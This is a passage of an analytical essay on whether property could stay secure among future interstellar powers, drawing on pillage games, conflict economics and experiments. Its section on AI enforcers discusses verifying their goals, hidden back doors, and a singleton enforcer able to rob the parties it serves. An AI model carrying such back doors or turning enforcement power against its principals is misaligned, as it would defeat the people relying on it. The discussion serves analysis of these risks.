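A large advantage in defence might not deter a patient conqueror. Suppose capturing a system uses 500 years of a star's output, and the conqueror then receives one star's output every year for ever. If it discounts the future at 1 percent a year, it values that income at only 100 years' output, so the attack isn't worthwhile. At 0.1 percent, it values the income at 1,000 years' output, twice what the attack used. Patience restrained the thief in Thompson's model because it wanted its victims to keep producing, but a conqueror who only wants the star has no such reason to hold back.

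An owner that expected to live for millions of years might discount the future very slowly, especially once it had no empty stars left to invest in. But forces that spend a century travelling to another star can't defend their home star, and other owners would see them leave. Attacking is therefore most attractive to a large power that can spare the forces, which is another reason why defence dominance protects equally powerful owners better than small ones.

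### What would settle the matter

The most important unknown is whether it takes more resources to destroy a solar collector from light years away or to replace it. If replacing it takes fewer resources at every useful range, an owner can outlast any attacker of its own size, and MacAskill's claim is probably right for a galaxy of roughly equal owners. If destroying it takes fewer, everyone is vulnerable to a first strike, even though nobody can easily capture anything, and powers might destroy one another's property more often than they take it.

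Engineers could work out parts of the answer long before anyone reached another star. They could test how well large groups of lasers focus, how far dust clouds stop fast projectiles, and whether thin collectors can dodge without losing much output. Experience within the solar system would give a good estimate of how fast self-building industry grows, and therefore how long a new colony would remain exposed. Physicists could also measure the masses of the Higgs boson and the top quark more precisely, since current theory uses both to estimate whether empty space is stable or could undergo vacuum decay. Undiscovered physics at higher energies could still change that estimate.

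## Whether agreements not to take can hold

Owners who can't defend their holdings alone may still be safe if they defend one another, and they don't necessarily need a treaty to do so. Assadi argued that owners would protect someone else's property because a thief might come for theirs next. Economists had already modeled a similar idea mathematically. *Pillage and property* (Jordan, 2006) introduced pillage games, in which any coalition can take from a less powerful one, always succeeds, and loses nothing in the process.

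Robbery can be certain and without loss to the robber when everyone knows who would win, because the weaker side may then give in without a fight. Rowat and Kerber (2014), in *Sufficient conditions for unique stable sets in three agent pillage games*, give the examples of merchant ships that surrender to pirates and opponents of a new government who still pay their taxes.

### Why a bystander should join in

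In a pillage game, agents share a fixed amount of wealth, and a formula determines each coalition's power. Adding members never weakens a coalition, and it becomes stronger if all its members become richer. In Jordan's leading case, "wealth is power", a coalition's power equals its members' total wealth.

One allocation overturns another if, before the change, the agents who would gain from it are together stronger than those who would lose. Agents whose holdings stay the same take no part. The core is the set of allocations that no other allocation overturns. If a group's power is its total wealth, the core contains only allocations in which one agent owns everything or two agents own half each. In any other allocation, some agent owns something but less than half, so the others can combine to rob that agent. An agent who owns more than half can rob the others alone.

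The core is a very strict test because it excludes an allocation even if the one replacing it would immediately be overturned. A less strict test is the stable set, a set of allocations in which none overturns another and at least one overturns any given allocation outside the set. With three agents and 100 units of wealth, Jordan's stable set has nine allocations in three patterns.

| Holdings | Versions | Why the allocation survives |
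|---|---|---|
| 100, 0, 0 | 3 | The owner has all the power |
| 50, 50, 0 | 3 | The two owners are equally strong |
| 50, 25, 25 | 3 | The two poorer agents together match the richest |

Every other division leads to one of these. An agent with more than half can take everything. If the richest agent has exactly half and the other two are unequal, the richer of those two robs the poorer. If nobody has half, two of the richest rob the third and end up with 50 each.

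In the last pattern in the table, the fear of being robbed next prevents the first robbery. A has 50 units, and B and C have 25 each. A can rob B if C stands aside, but A will then have 75 units and can rob C as well. *Rational Expectations and Farsighted Stability* (Dutta and Vohra, 2016) points out that C should not stay neutral if it sees this coming. C therefore has a reason to join B even if it doesn't like B or owe it anything. Together they have 50 units against A's 50, and a tie is not enough for a robbery.

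A could instead invite B to help rob C, but B should refuse. A gains only if it ends up with more than 50 units, and it could then rob B too. In the robbery cycle described earlier, any two agents could rob the third however rich it was. When wealth is power, that cycle stops after one robbery, with two agents holding 45 units each.

The same reasoning extends to more agents. With holdings of 50, 25, 12.5 and 12.5, the agent with 25 can't rob the two poorest if they stand together, and the agent with 50 can't rob the other three. In every allocation in Jordan's stable set, each agent holds nothing, everything, or a fraction reached by repeated halving, such as a half, a quarter or an eighth. For four agents, the set contains 35 allocations, only one of which is equal. With ten agents who all own something, the richest can own 256 times as much as the poorest.

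### How fragile the balance is

Jordan proved that every stable set in a pillage game contains only finitely many allocations, so almost any division that might arise will fall outside it. The stable divisions also depend on exact ties. Suppose A starts with 50 units and grows by 2 percent a year, while B and C start with 25 each and grow by 1 percent. After a year, A has 51 units and the others have 50.5 between them, so A can take everything.

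A defensive advantage would strengthen mutual protection and make the balance more stable. If attackers needed more than 1.5 times the defenders' strength, B and C could hold A off together until A owned over 60 percent of all wealth. If attackers needed more than twice the defenders' strength, even three equal owners would be safe, whereas in Jordan's version they can't stay at peace.

Some pillage games have no stable set. Suppose each of three agents has 10 units of fighting strength in addition to its wealth. If A owns 55 of the 100 units of wealth, it is exactly as strong as B and C together. B, the richer of these two, can take from C while A stays out of the fight. But if C loses all its wealth, it has nothing left to defend and drops out, and A can then rob B. B should therefore leave C something, but whatever amount it leaves, it would do better to leave half as much. Since B has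 no best place to stop, no stable set exists. Rowat and Kerber attribute the lack of stable sets in a broad class of three-agent games to problems like this one. When there is no stable set, we can't use this kind of stability to predict what the agents would do, but they wouldn't necessarily fight forever.

Other games have several stable sets. Rowat and Kerber proved that a three-agent game has at most one, containing no more than 15 allocations, if the agents have the same inherent strength and power responds smoothly to wealth and membership. Mackenzie, Kerber and Rowat (2015), in *Pillage games with multiple stable sets*, dropped the condition of equal inherent strength. In their first example, one strong agent can rob three weak ones except at four special divisions of wealth, where the weak agents together just match it. Each of these divisions overturns one of the others, in a circle.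 A stable set can contain either of two pairs from the four. A larger version with 31 agents can have 1,024 stable sets. The balance of power alone doesn't determine which stable set the agents will treat as settled, so that would depend on custom or history.

### What the agents expect to happen next

Jordan's result can be restated for agents who look ahead and share an expectation about where each allocation will lead. Jung (2008), in *Spatial Pillage Game*, explains that Jordan calls an expectation consistent if the agents expect only rational robberies and expect an allocation to last only if no rational robbery is possible. Under such an expectation, C treats the attack on B as an attack on itself.

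Dutta and Vohra also consider a rule under which only the immediate victim resists, so C stays out while A robs B. Under that rule, the only farsighted stable set is the core, and the division into 50, 25 and 25 is no longer safe. Foresight makes things worse when the others cannot intervene, because A also looks ahead and sees that it can rob them one at a time.

Whether a bystander can intervene depends partly on distance. In Jung's version of the game, agents live in different regions and can combine forces only by meeting in the same region. When agents look ahead, the stable allocations of wealth are much the same as Jordan's. But Jung's agents can reach any region in a single move, so the model doesn't cover an ally who arrives decades after the attack. For powers around different stars, Dutta and Vohra's rule may be more accurate, unless allies station forces with one another in advance.

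Agents may also refrain from robbing others because they distrust their partners. Suppose four agents have 25 units each, and A and B consider robbing D. They would then have 37.5 each, and C would still have 25. If A and B expect to rob C together next and finish with 50 each, they will go ahead. But A could do better by robbing C alone, which would give it 62.5 units, and then robbing B. If B expects this, B won't help rob D. Dutta and Vohra prove that equal division among four agents therefore survives a strict test of rational expectations. Equal division among eight, sixteen and so on also survives, but a division into 50, 25 and 25 does not.

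If power comes from something nobody can steal, great strength may be a disadvantage. Dutta and Vohra discuss a model by Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin in which a coalition with more than half the total strength can expel everyone else for good. Suppose A, B, C and D have strengths of 8, 6, 4 and 2, and the survivors share all wealth in proportion to strength. B, C and D expel A, because each gets a larger share when its partners are weaker. B and C could then expel D, but C refuses because B would then be strong enough to expel C. D refuses to help B expel C for the same reason. The three therefore stay together, and only A, the strongest, loses its property.

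### Survival without secure holdings

An owner can survive and still lose much of what it has. Ordeshook, Niou and Rose (1989) distinguish two kinds of stability among sovereign states. Under system stability, no state faces a loss of sovereignty. Under resource stability, wealth and power shift between states only because some economies do better than others. Resource stability is much closer to what people mean by secure property.

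A power can survive without keeping all its resources. Suppose A, B and C have 40, 35 and 25 units, and only a power or coalition with more than half of all resources can take anything. A and B threaten to divide C's holdings. B will insist that A end up with no more than 50 units, since A could otherwise take everything, so A can gain at most 10. C can offer A those 10 units to call off the attack, which leaves the three with 50, 35 and 15. No coalition can then win without A, and neither B nor C should help A get past half. C has survived but has given up 40 percent of its resources.

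Jordan's *Majority rule with dollar voting* analyses a game with this rule, and allocations in which one player has exactly half the wealth are important there too. The rule matters because if B needed only to be stronger than C, it could rob C as soon as A had taken its payment, and the payment would have gained C very little.

In *Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, Niou and Ordeshook (1990) ask whether an anarchic system could preserve every state without outside enforcement. In their model, states take turns moving, and each wants as much as possible of a single resource, which also enables it to defeat adversaries. Every agreement has to be one that the states would choose to keep. Niou and Ordeshook conclude that anarchy yields stability in at least one possible world, "albeit an abstract one". This refutes the claim that anarchy must destroy some states, but it doesn't show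 that most anarchic worlds would be stable. A state whose sovereignty is guaranteed could also still lose resources to others.

*Alliances in Anarchic International Systems* (1994) applies a model of this kind to alliances. It criticises earlier work based on cooperative game theory for ignoring how members would enforce their agreements. The same criticism applies to pillage games. B and C have a good reason to stand together, but the game assumes that they will combine their full strength once they want to, so neither can arrive late or send only half its forces.

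### Property without courts

Property may also last because everyone expects theft to go badly for at least one of the thieves. *Stability and efficiency in a model of production and pillage* (Chaturvedi, 2021) studies a productive asset that can't be split up, in a society with no legal way to enforce ownership. A coalition can use the asset to produce wealth, or seize it from a weaker coalition. Chaturvedi finds that, for a wide range of technologies, expectations alone can stabilise efficient arrangements.

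In one of Chaturvedi's proofs, an asset produces most when everyone shares ownership, and numbers count heavily in a fight. If a group seizes the asset, everyone else can join all but one of the robbers against the last one. They can then bring everybody back into production, leaving that one agent poorer than before the theft. An agent who expects this won't join the robbery, so no police force is needed.

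But Chaturvedi uses a cautious test of stability devised by the economist Michael Chwe. It counts an arrangement as stable if every departure from it could end badly for someone who took part, even if that ending is unlikely. Dutta and Vohra give an example in which A and B have 1 unit each. A can make a move that lets B choose between two outcomes. One gives A 10 units and B 20, and the other gives A nothing and B 10. B would take the 20, so A should make the move. Chwe's test still counts the starting point as stable, because B might choose the outcome that is worse for both.

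Chaturvedi's result therefore shows only that expectations could enforce property. The owners would also have to form those expectations. People who grow up under the same customs may do so easily, but Torres's mutually incomprehensible species might not. Bloch and van den Nouweland (2017), in *Farsighted Stability with Heterogeneous Expectations*, prove that a farsighted stable set always exists if agents may hold different expectations. But when expectations differ, some agents will be wrong about what would follow a theft, and they may learn this only by stealing.

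### Promises when power shifts

Even agents who understand one another perfectly may be unable to make a lasting bargain if their relative power is changing. Suppose A and B share an income of 100 units a year. A war would give the winner all future income but destroy a fifth of it. This year A would win with probability 0.7, so fighting is worth 56 units a year to A on average and 24 to B. Both would do better by splitting the income peacefully, 60 to 40.

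Next year, however, B will be stronger and would win with probability 0.7. B can then demand at least 56 units a year, which leaves A with no more than 44. Even if B gives A the whole income this year, A gets 44 units more than it would by fighting now, but 12 fewer in every later year. A should therefore attack immediately unless it discounts the future by more than about 27 percent a year.

This is the commitment problem. B would promise to accept 40 units a year for ever, but A knows that B will have no reason to keep the promise once B is stronger. Better information wouldn't help, because neither side is mistaken. Patience makes the problem worse, since a patient A cares more about the years when it would be weaker.

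Peace can survive without a promise if war would destroy enough of the income, about 29 percent in this example. A slower shift in power also helps, and B could slow it by giving A territory or weapons that would keep A strong. Such a transfer works better than a promise because A already has the territory or weapons when B becomes tempted to cheat, but B has to give up some of its future strength.

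### AI systems as enforcers

B's promise would also be credible if an enforcer that B couldn't later overrule made B keep it. Human enforcers are unreliable over long periods because they die, change their minds or want things for themselves. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that AI systems at least as capable as humans could remove most of these weaknesses. Its main claim is that if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up an institution run by such systems, and gave it the means to defend itself, the institution could keep pursuing the goals they chose for millions of years. One of the goals it mentions is enforcing a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction, and enforcing a ban on expropriation would be similar.

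To set up such a treaty, the parties would first agree on its terms and on what should happen in disputed cases. They would then build AI systems whose goal is to uphold the treaty, whichever party benefits. Each party would test the systems in simulations, including situations that give the systems an incentive to take sides, and inspect their reasoning as far as the technology allowed. The parties would complete these checks before giving the systems weapons, sensors and the factories needed to replace this equipment.

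Stored copies of the original AI systems, or of human minds from the time of the signing, would preserve the meaning of the agreement as well as its wording. If, for instance, the terms didn't say whether one power may build solar collectors that block another's sunlight, the institution could start up a copy, tell it the facts and ask for a ruling. Error correction could keep the stored data intact for an extremely long time, and copies in many places would survive any local disaster.

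Copies might also reduce the delays that Torres expected would defeat any cosmic government. Identical enforcers stationed around every star with their own forces could apply the same rules without waiting for orders. The enforcers at each star would still need enough strength to defeat a local power, which would have a long time to study them.

The enforcers might change as they learned about the world. Forethought suggests resetting them often to a well-tested state, having fresh copies supervise experienced ones, and letting many copies vote. If each of 11 copies has a 10 percent chance of misjudging a case, and their errors are independent, the majority will be wrong only about once in 3,400 cases. But if all the copies share a flaw, or the same clever argument persuades them all, their errors will not be independent and a vote will reproduce the mistake. A very cautious institution could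 refuse to consider arguments that might change its goals, or even stop philosophical and technical progress, but its members might find these restrictions worse than an occasional theft.

### What could break such a treaty

The most dangerous time is probably the beginning. Forethought acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to give advanced AI systems exactly the goals their designers intend, though it expects that the problem can be solved with enough time and effort. Assadi's worry about hidden back doors also applies here.

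Verification has to cover the parties as well as the enforcer. A power that secretly kept a weapons factory, or sent a ship out of the treaty's reach before signing, could return later with forces that nobody had counted. Handing over weapons also shifts power. If A disarms a month before B, B has a month to break the agreement. The parties could disarm in small steps, each checking the other before going further, so that cheating at any one step would gain little.

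An enforcer that worked perfectly could hold the parties to terms that they all came to regret but had made impossible to change. They could include an amendment procedure, but a power that gained control of it could legalise its own thefts. Requiring unanimous consent would prevent this, although it would also let any one party block a sensible change indefinitely.

Outsiders could also attack the treaty's members. Forethought excludes alien civilisations from its claim because they might already be stronger at first contact. Independent colonies that had never joined the treaty could pose the same threat.

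### When an enforcer becomes a singleton

Whether the parties to such a treaty have formed a singleton depends on how strong the enforcer is compared with all of them together. Suppose ten parties each have 1 unit of strength. The enforcer needs at least 8 units to protect any one of them from the other nine. With at least 8 but fewer than 10, it could uphold property without being supreme, since the ten parties could still overthrow it if they all agreed.

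The range is dangerous, though, because an enforcer with more than 8 units could rob everyone else with the help of one accomplice. With exactly 8, the two would only match the other nine parties. A defensive advantage would help again. If each unit of defence cancelled two units of attack, the enforcer would need only 3.5 units to protect a single victim, and at that strength it would need six accomplices to conquer the rest.

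The institution that Forethought describes is far stronger than this. It has uncontested military and economic dominance, watches everyone else closely enough to prevent rivals from arming, and can stop people from leaving to settle space beyond its control. It is a singleton by Bostrom's definition, even if it only prevents theft and the parties otherwise run their own affairs. If the parties instead enforce a treaty with their own forces, as B and C do when they stand together against A, the world remains multipolar. But they are then exposed to every change in their relative strength, which is why they might want a singleton.

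## Whether the balance of power would keep shifting

A peaceful division of resources can change the balance of power it was based on. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi imagines two countries that agree the first would have a 60 percent chance of winning a war. They could avoid the war by giving the first country 60 percent of the disputed resources. But those resources might make the first country stronger, and it could then demand more.

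Whether the demands stop depends on decisiveness, m. If the two countries can fight only with the disputed resources, their shares change as in the earlier toy calculation. At m = 1 the division lasts, but at m = 2 successive demands raise the first country's share to 69, 84, 96 and then 99.8 percent without a battle.

Even a division of power that is otherwise stable may not last if someone invents a new technology, one side grows faster, or agents spread whose values make them better competitors.

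### When invention runs out

North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons and the artillery aimed at Seoul make it very dangerous to attack. A reliable defense against both would remove that protection almost immediately.

Surprises of this kind may eventually stop. In Hear This Idea's *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi gives an argument he associates with the futurist Eric Drexler. The laws of nature are fixed, so most tasks probably have a best method, and the closer people come to it, the less they have left to gain. Output must also stop growing at some point. At 2 percent a year, it would multiply by about 10^86 in 10,000 years, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms.

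At technological maturity, no power could pull ahead by inventing something, and those behind could catch up. Assadi also told Hear This Idea that the biggest social changes in history came with new ways of producing things, such as farming and industry. If only a few such changes remain, political upheaval may become rarer.

This is a good reason to expect one cause of upheaval to disappear in the very long run. But powers with the same technology may still own very different amounts of resources. And if the best possible weapons favour attackers, technological maturity would make the attackers' advantage permanent.

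The period before maturity could be less stable than any past period. Hanson, in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, notes that the economy has doubled about every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution, and suggests from earlier accelerations that it might one day double every two weeks. A power three months ahead of an otherwise identical rival would be about 1 percent larger at the 15-year pace, but about 90 times as large at the two-week pace. Growth that fast would soon reach physical limits, but the leader might be able to disable all its rivals before then.

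### Outgrowing the rest

A power can also fall far behind although nobody takes anything from it. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, explains how this might happen. If all countries grow by the same percentage each year, their relative sizes stay the same. But once AI and robots can do all the work, a country can use its output to build more workers, and larger economies may then grow faster. The essay illustrates this with the formula

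Y = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is the time in years, and k sets the speed of growth. If k is 0.001, a country with an output of 60 units initially grows at 6 percent a year, and one with 40 units at 4 percent.

| Year | Larger country's output | Smaller country's output | Larger country's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
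| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |
| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The smaller country ends up almost three times as rich as it was, but its share of output falls from 40 to 2 percent. Two months later the formula gives the larger country infinite output, so actual growth would have to slow before then.

Once the leader reached the limits of technology, the other country could catch up. Davidson therefore expects such a lead to be temporary unless the leader uses it to claim new resources. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so almost all of it is still unclaimed. If the two countries divided this energy in proportion to their output in year 16.5, the leader would get 98 percent, and the other country couldn't increase its share by catching up in technology.

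Trade makes it harder for one country to get so far ahead. Countries that trade freely grow like one large economy, so a country with 25 percent of world output, roughly the US share, would grow more slowly than a bloc of all the others. A country on its own would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest combined. Davidson thinks AI could raise the US share to about 70 percent, by analogy with Britain, whose share rose about eightfold during the Industrial Revolution.

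Copying is a bigger obstacle to one country outgrowing the rest. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for long periods by adopting technology that already existed. A leading country could try to keep its inventions to itself, but its companies would want to sell them abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. The essay tentatively concludes that the leader could probably outgrow everyone else, but only if it made a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading.

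A coalition that made this effort would also set a precedent that could be used against its own members. If 51 of 100 equal members outgrew the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson replies that a shared ideology might hold the coalition together, and that a single country's government could stop its regions from splitting off. The second reply is convincing for one country, but independent powers have no shared government that could stop a split.

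### Losing a share without losing property

An owner that grows more slowly than others keeps everything it had, but its share of the total shrinks. If it only wants to go on living as before, it has lost nothing. The distribution of resources can still count as stable in the strict sense, since nobody has used force or threats. Even a perfectly enforced treaty against expropriation wouldn't protect the owner's share.

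But its safety depends on relative strength. With the 5-to-1 defensive advantage from the earlier example, the smaller country in the table can easily hold off the larger one at the start. By year 16.5, the larger country could overwhelm it with a tenth of its own output. Uneven growth can therefore create the commitment problem, and so a reason to attack early, even between powers that have never stolen from each other.

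Theft might become less tempting as everyone gets richer. Drawing on work by Ben Garfinkel, Assadi described to Hear This Idea two equally rich people, one of whom could attack the other with a 60 percent chance of doubling their own wealth and a 40 percent chance of dying. Someone with a thousand dollars might take that gamble, but a billionaire would gain very little from a second billion. In the paper, Assadi notes that this depends on present human psychology, which may change. Greater wealth would not restrain an agent that was never satisfied with what it had.

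### Values that compete better

In a 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguished two ways in which competition could lead to a bad future. In one, all sides lose something they would give up other things to keep. For example, two powers racing to settle the universe might burn half the resources of every galaxy they reach to arrive at the next one slightly sooner. If both slowed down equally, each would end up with the same galaxies and twice as much left in them. Carlsmith is optimistic about avoiding many losses of this kind, because everyone wants to avoid them and better technology may make promises easier to enforce.

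In the other case, some values compete better than others. Having better or worse goals doesn't by itself give a power this advantage. A power that wants to create happy lives and one that wants to make paperclips can gather resources in exactly the same way, and act differently only once they have them. Carlsmith calls this idea the strategy-stealing assumption, a term from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, and argues that it may well be false in important cases.

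His main example is "locusts", agents that want only to expand and consume. A locust would burn a galaxy to travel 1 percent faster. The paperclip maker would agree to stop such waste if its rivals did too, because it wants the galaxy for paperclips. A locust has no use for what the agreement would save, so such a bargain can't restrain it. Others could still stop it by force, but if attack were easy, they would have to match its weapons, and a locust doesn't mind putting everything it has into them.

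Less extreme agents might have advantages too. They might be willing to lie, have no frail humans to protect, or not care whether their successors shared their values. Carlsmith proposes preventing the most dangerous kinds of agent from arising or becoming powerful, though the amount of control this might require frightens him.

### The race for empty stars

Competition could favour expansionist values even in a universe without theft. Assadi told the podcast Hear This Idea that if whoever reached a star kept it permanently, and nobody could use violence, the groups most obsessed with grabbing stars might still end up with most of space. Suppose two peaceful groups start with the same number of stars, and one triples its holdings every thousand years while the other doubles them. After 10,000 years, the slower group has lost no stars but owns less than 2 percent of their combined total.

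Hanson modeled what such a race might do to the settlers. In his model, a wave of colonists spreads from Earth a million years from now, when technology has almost stopped improving and everyone has access to it. They travel between "oases", such as stars, in craft he calls seeds. Each seed uses an oasis's resources to build more seeds.

Even small differences in speed eventually leave only the fastest strategies at the edge of the colonization wave. If one lineage averages 50 percent of the speed of light, including stops, and another 49 percent, the first will be 1,000 light years ahead after 100,000 years. Colonists at the edge devote almost nothing to luxuries, neglect the long-term condition of each oasis, and accept risks so high that on average only one seed from each oasis succeeds. Those who fall behind take even greater risks to catch up.

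Property behind the frontier could be very secure. Hanson expects that if even a few colonists stay at each oasis, they will develop it and be able to repel invaders indefinitely. Competition selects only weakly against leaving some colonists behind, so the permanent owners could have almost any values. But their security follows from the model's assumption that invading a developed oasis uses more resources than the invader gains. In the model, long-range weapons might also be able to destroy an oasis, so its owners would be safer from theft than from destruction.

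The end of invention would rule out surprise weapons, but it could also put the frontier beyond anyone's control. While the region around Earth is still growing or innovating quickly, it can send richer and more advanced forces to overtake colonists who break its rules. Once progress slows, those colonists can outrun any punishment. Hanson claims only that there is at least a 5 percent chance that his assumptions fit at least 5 percent of humanity's descendants.

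### How much other goals slow a coloniser

Carl Shulman argued in 2012 that colonisers with other goals could keep up with the locusts. He imagined a civilisation, the Eudaimonians, that wants to fill the universe with happy lives. It can spread at nearly full speed first and start creating those lives only when it has no more distant galaxies to reach. Until then, its craft differ from the locusts' only in their instructions for later.

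Those instructions take up very little room. Each craft already has to store an AI, astronomical maps and a huge amount of technical information, so Shulman estimated that the extra instructions might add one part in a billion to its data. The data would be only a small part of the craft's mass, so the instructions might slow it by one part in a trillion. Over 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would fall behind by

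10,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000,000,000 = 0.01 light years

Light covers that distance in about four days. Accidents and uneven gaps between stars would matter far more. Even this tiny handicap would eventually be fatal in an endless universe, but the expansion of space puts everything beyond the nearest few billion light years out of reach.

Hanson agreed in a comment that the strategy could work, but said it would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming patience into a machine is easier than finding a patient human. Error-correcting codes could also keep the machine's goals from changing on the way.

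The calculation covers only the weight of the instructions. Locusts might also gain an advantage by burning resources for increases in speed too small to interest anyone else. The Eudaimonians would match them only while the extra speed increased the total resources available for happy lives. How much this matters depends on how close to the speed of light ordinary colonisers can get. If they can reach 99 percent of it, Shulman's conclusion is probably right, because locusts couldn't go much more than 1 percent faster, however much they burned. The conclusion also assumes that ordinary colonisers can defend what they have claimed without using most of it up.

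### A future that almost nobody would choose

Assadi calls the broader danger an evolutionary future, in which competition pushes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. This definition doesn't require the result to be bad, or to be disliked by the agents living in it, who may have evolved to enjoy it.

The main historical example is the rise of farming. Farmers got more food from each piece of land than hunter-gatherers did, so their populations grew larger and they tended to win fights over territory, even though early farmers were more malnourished and diseased. Nobody had to choose farming for the whole world, because farmers gradually took the land of people who rejected it.

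Assadi identifies three things that could prevent an evolutionary future. A world government could ban profitable but harmful practices. Independent powers could also agree on limits and enforce them together. In the Turkish fishing community of Alanya, for example, each licensed fisher got a numbered spot and moved one place over every day, and the fishers themselves caught anyone who cheated. Finally, defence could be so strong that each group could ignore its competitors. Some hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands kept their way of life because farmers had no ships that could reach them.

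None of these is sure to work, but Assadi argues that an evolutionary future would be unavoidable if all three were missing. Its probability is therefore at least as high as the probability of that happening. For example, someone might think there is a 50 percent chance of no world government, a 50 percent chance that strong coordination will then be missing too, and a 40 percent chance that defence will also be too weak. Multiplying these gives a minimum of 10 percent.

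The paper gives no definite figure. In the interview with Hear This Idea, Assadi gave roughly one in ten as a lower bound, so humanity's chance of choosing its future may be below 90 percent. For instance, a world government could exist and still fail to control competition. The paper's formula also leaves out the chance that humanity dies out or loses control to AI first.

Even in an evolutionary future, powers wouldn't necessarily keep taking resources from one another. Competition over unclaimed stars could determine whose values fill the universe and then stop once every star had an owner. Strong defence is therefore a less complete safeguard than it seems. It lets owners live as they like, but the competition for stars may already have determined who the owners are.

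Competition between established owners could last much longer. Assadi points out that technology has recently changed too quickly for the practices best suited to one period to spread everywhere. If technology stopped changing, the best practices would have time to spread, and a single way of life might then last indefinitely. But there may be no single best competitor. Carlsmith notes that a shark beats a gorilla in water and loses to it on land. If strategy A beat B, B beat C, and C beat A, power could keep changing hands without any new inventions, provided that owners could still take one another's territory. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will put separate groups of galaxies permanently out of one another's reach, but rivals within the same group will still be able to fight.

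## What experiments with people and artificial agents show

The formal models predict what agents would do if they responded to incentives in particular ways. Researchers have tested some of these predictions by giving people, and later AI systems, resources they can use to produce things, take from others, or defend what they have. These experiments last weeks at most, so they are better evidence of how agents respond to a set of rules than of where a system would end up after a million years.

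### Rich and poor rivals in the laboratory

A model by Hirshleifer predicts that a poorer power will often catch up with a richer rival. If taking leads to consolidation, the richer power should instead pull further ahead with each conflict. In the model, two rivals each divide their resources between production and fighting, and the contest success function then divides their combined output between them. Suppose the richer rival starts with 24 units of resources and the poorer one with 8.

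| Decisiveness m | Richer side spends on fighting | Poorer side spends on fighting | Richer side's income | Poorer side's income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 11 | 8 | 10.2 | 2.8 |

At m = 1, the poorer rival puts everything into fighting and ends up with as much as the richer one. Both do best by putting the same amount into fighting, because an extra unit reduces the common output by the same amount and wins the same share of it, whichever rival adds it. At m = 4, the poorer rival can't match the amount the richer one puts into fighting, and the richer one's lead grows from 3:1 to about 3.6:1.

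*Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?* (Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith, 1998) tested the model in 24 experiments with 279 people, who chose how much to put into production and how much into appropriation. It found support for what Hirshleifer called the paradox of power, in which the poorer side fights harder and gains relative to the richer one. According to *The Paradox of Power* (2008), by the same economists, the richer side gains relative to the poorer one only when conflict is decisive enough.

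This is a good reason not to assume that every lead grows. But in this model, both sides compete for everything they produce, and the model stops after the output is divided once. In the model by Dziubiński and colleagues, power consolidates because a ruler uses the spoils of one war to win the next.

*Ruling the Roost* (2024) comes closer to testing that mechanism. Six players competed for prizes called chickens. In a version with patronage, winning a chicken made a player more likely to win others later. On average, the top player won almost half of the chickens and the bottom player won 2 percent. Without patronage, winning made later wins less likely, and the top and bottom players won 20 and 13 percent, close to the equal share of 17 percent. Patronage therefore concentrated power, though less than the theory predicted.

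### Theft, defence and custom

The philosopher Robert Nozick argued that people without a state would form associations to protect one another. In *Anarchy, Groups, and Conflict* (2012), participants had a commodity that they could use to earn money, plunder others or protect themselves. Some could also form groups and pool their resources. Forming groups didn't make participants more cooperative and may have made conflict worse.

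In pillage games, agents who can combine to protect themselves can just as easily combine to rob someone else, unless they look ahead as Jordan's agents do. This may explain the experiment's result, which is a reason not to assume that people will find the protective alliance on their own.

People's expectations of one another may depend on where they come from. *Security of Property as a Public Good* (2012) compared participants in Austria, Mexico, Mongolia, South Korea and the United States. Those from countries with more trust, or where people felt safer, stole less at first and put more into production. Those from countries with better political institutions were more supportive of protecting property collectively. The rules of the experiment also affected how secure property was.

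These differences fit the model by Eggert and colleagues, in which expectations help determine how much a society fights. However, the participants had learned their habits under governments, so the experiment doesn't show whether agents who had never had a government would develop the same habits.

Whalers in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries developed customs for deciding who owned a whale when several ships had chased it. One theory is that they chose whichever rule wasted the least effort, so different kinds of whale led to different rules. In *The Ecological and Civil Mainsprings of Property*, Wilson, Jaworski and colleagues recreated the hunt in a laboratory and found that changing the prey wasn't enough to produce different rules. The participants also had to be civil-minded. An efficient property rule may therefore fail to appear even when everyone would gain from it. Torres's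 mutually distrustful species would be in a worse position than these participants to develop one.

### Learning agents that held territory

In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017), Perolat, Beattie and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind put twelve agents in a simple video game. The agents started with no human habits, and each learned by trial and error to collect as many apples as possible. Apples grew back faster when there were more apples nearby, and never grew back in an area that the agents had stripped bare. An agent could also fire a beam that removed another agent from the game for 25 steps, but hitting another agent earned no points.

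For about the first 900 games, the agents hardly used the beam and collected plenty of apples. Then they became so good at harvesting that they stripped the whole map. At the worst point, they collected less than half as many apples as when they moved at random. After about 1,500 games, they shot one another more and more often, and the harvest recovered to slightly above its original level. Some agents were always out of action, which gave the apples time to grow back.

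Most of the formal models treat fighting as pure waste, but here it increased output by keeping agents away from a resource they would otherwise have exhausted. Even so, the agents fought more than was good for the group. Late in training, each agent did better by shooting, no matter what the others did, but the group would have collected the most if seven of the twelve had not shot.

In another version, only one agent had the beam. It learned to keep the others out of a small territory, left enough apples there for them to grow back, and collected more than the others, who depleted the rest of the map. Perolat and colleagues then gave every agent the beam again and built maps with walled regions. The easier a region was to guard, the more unequal the results became. The first agent to learn how to guard a region had only a temporary advantage on one map, but on another, where one region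 was more fertile than the rest, the others never caught up.

This supports part of MacAskill's argument about the stars, since easy defence can turn an early lead into a lasting one. But the agents couldn't talk, form alliances or store up strength, and the map reset after every game. The experiment therefore tests how exclusion affects a shared resource, but not whether an owner could survive a growing empire or a coalition.

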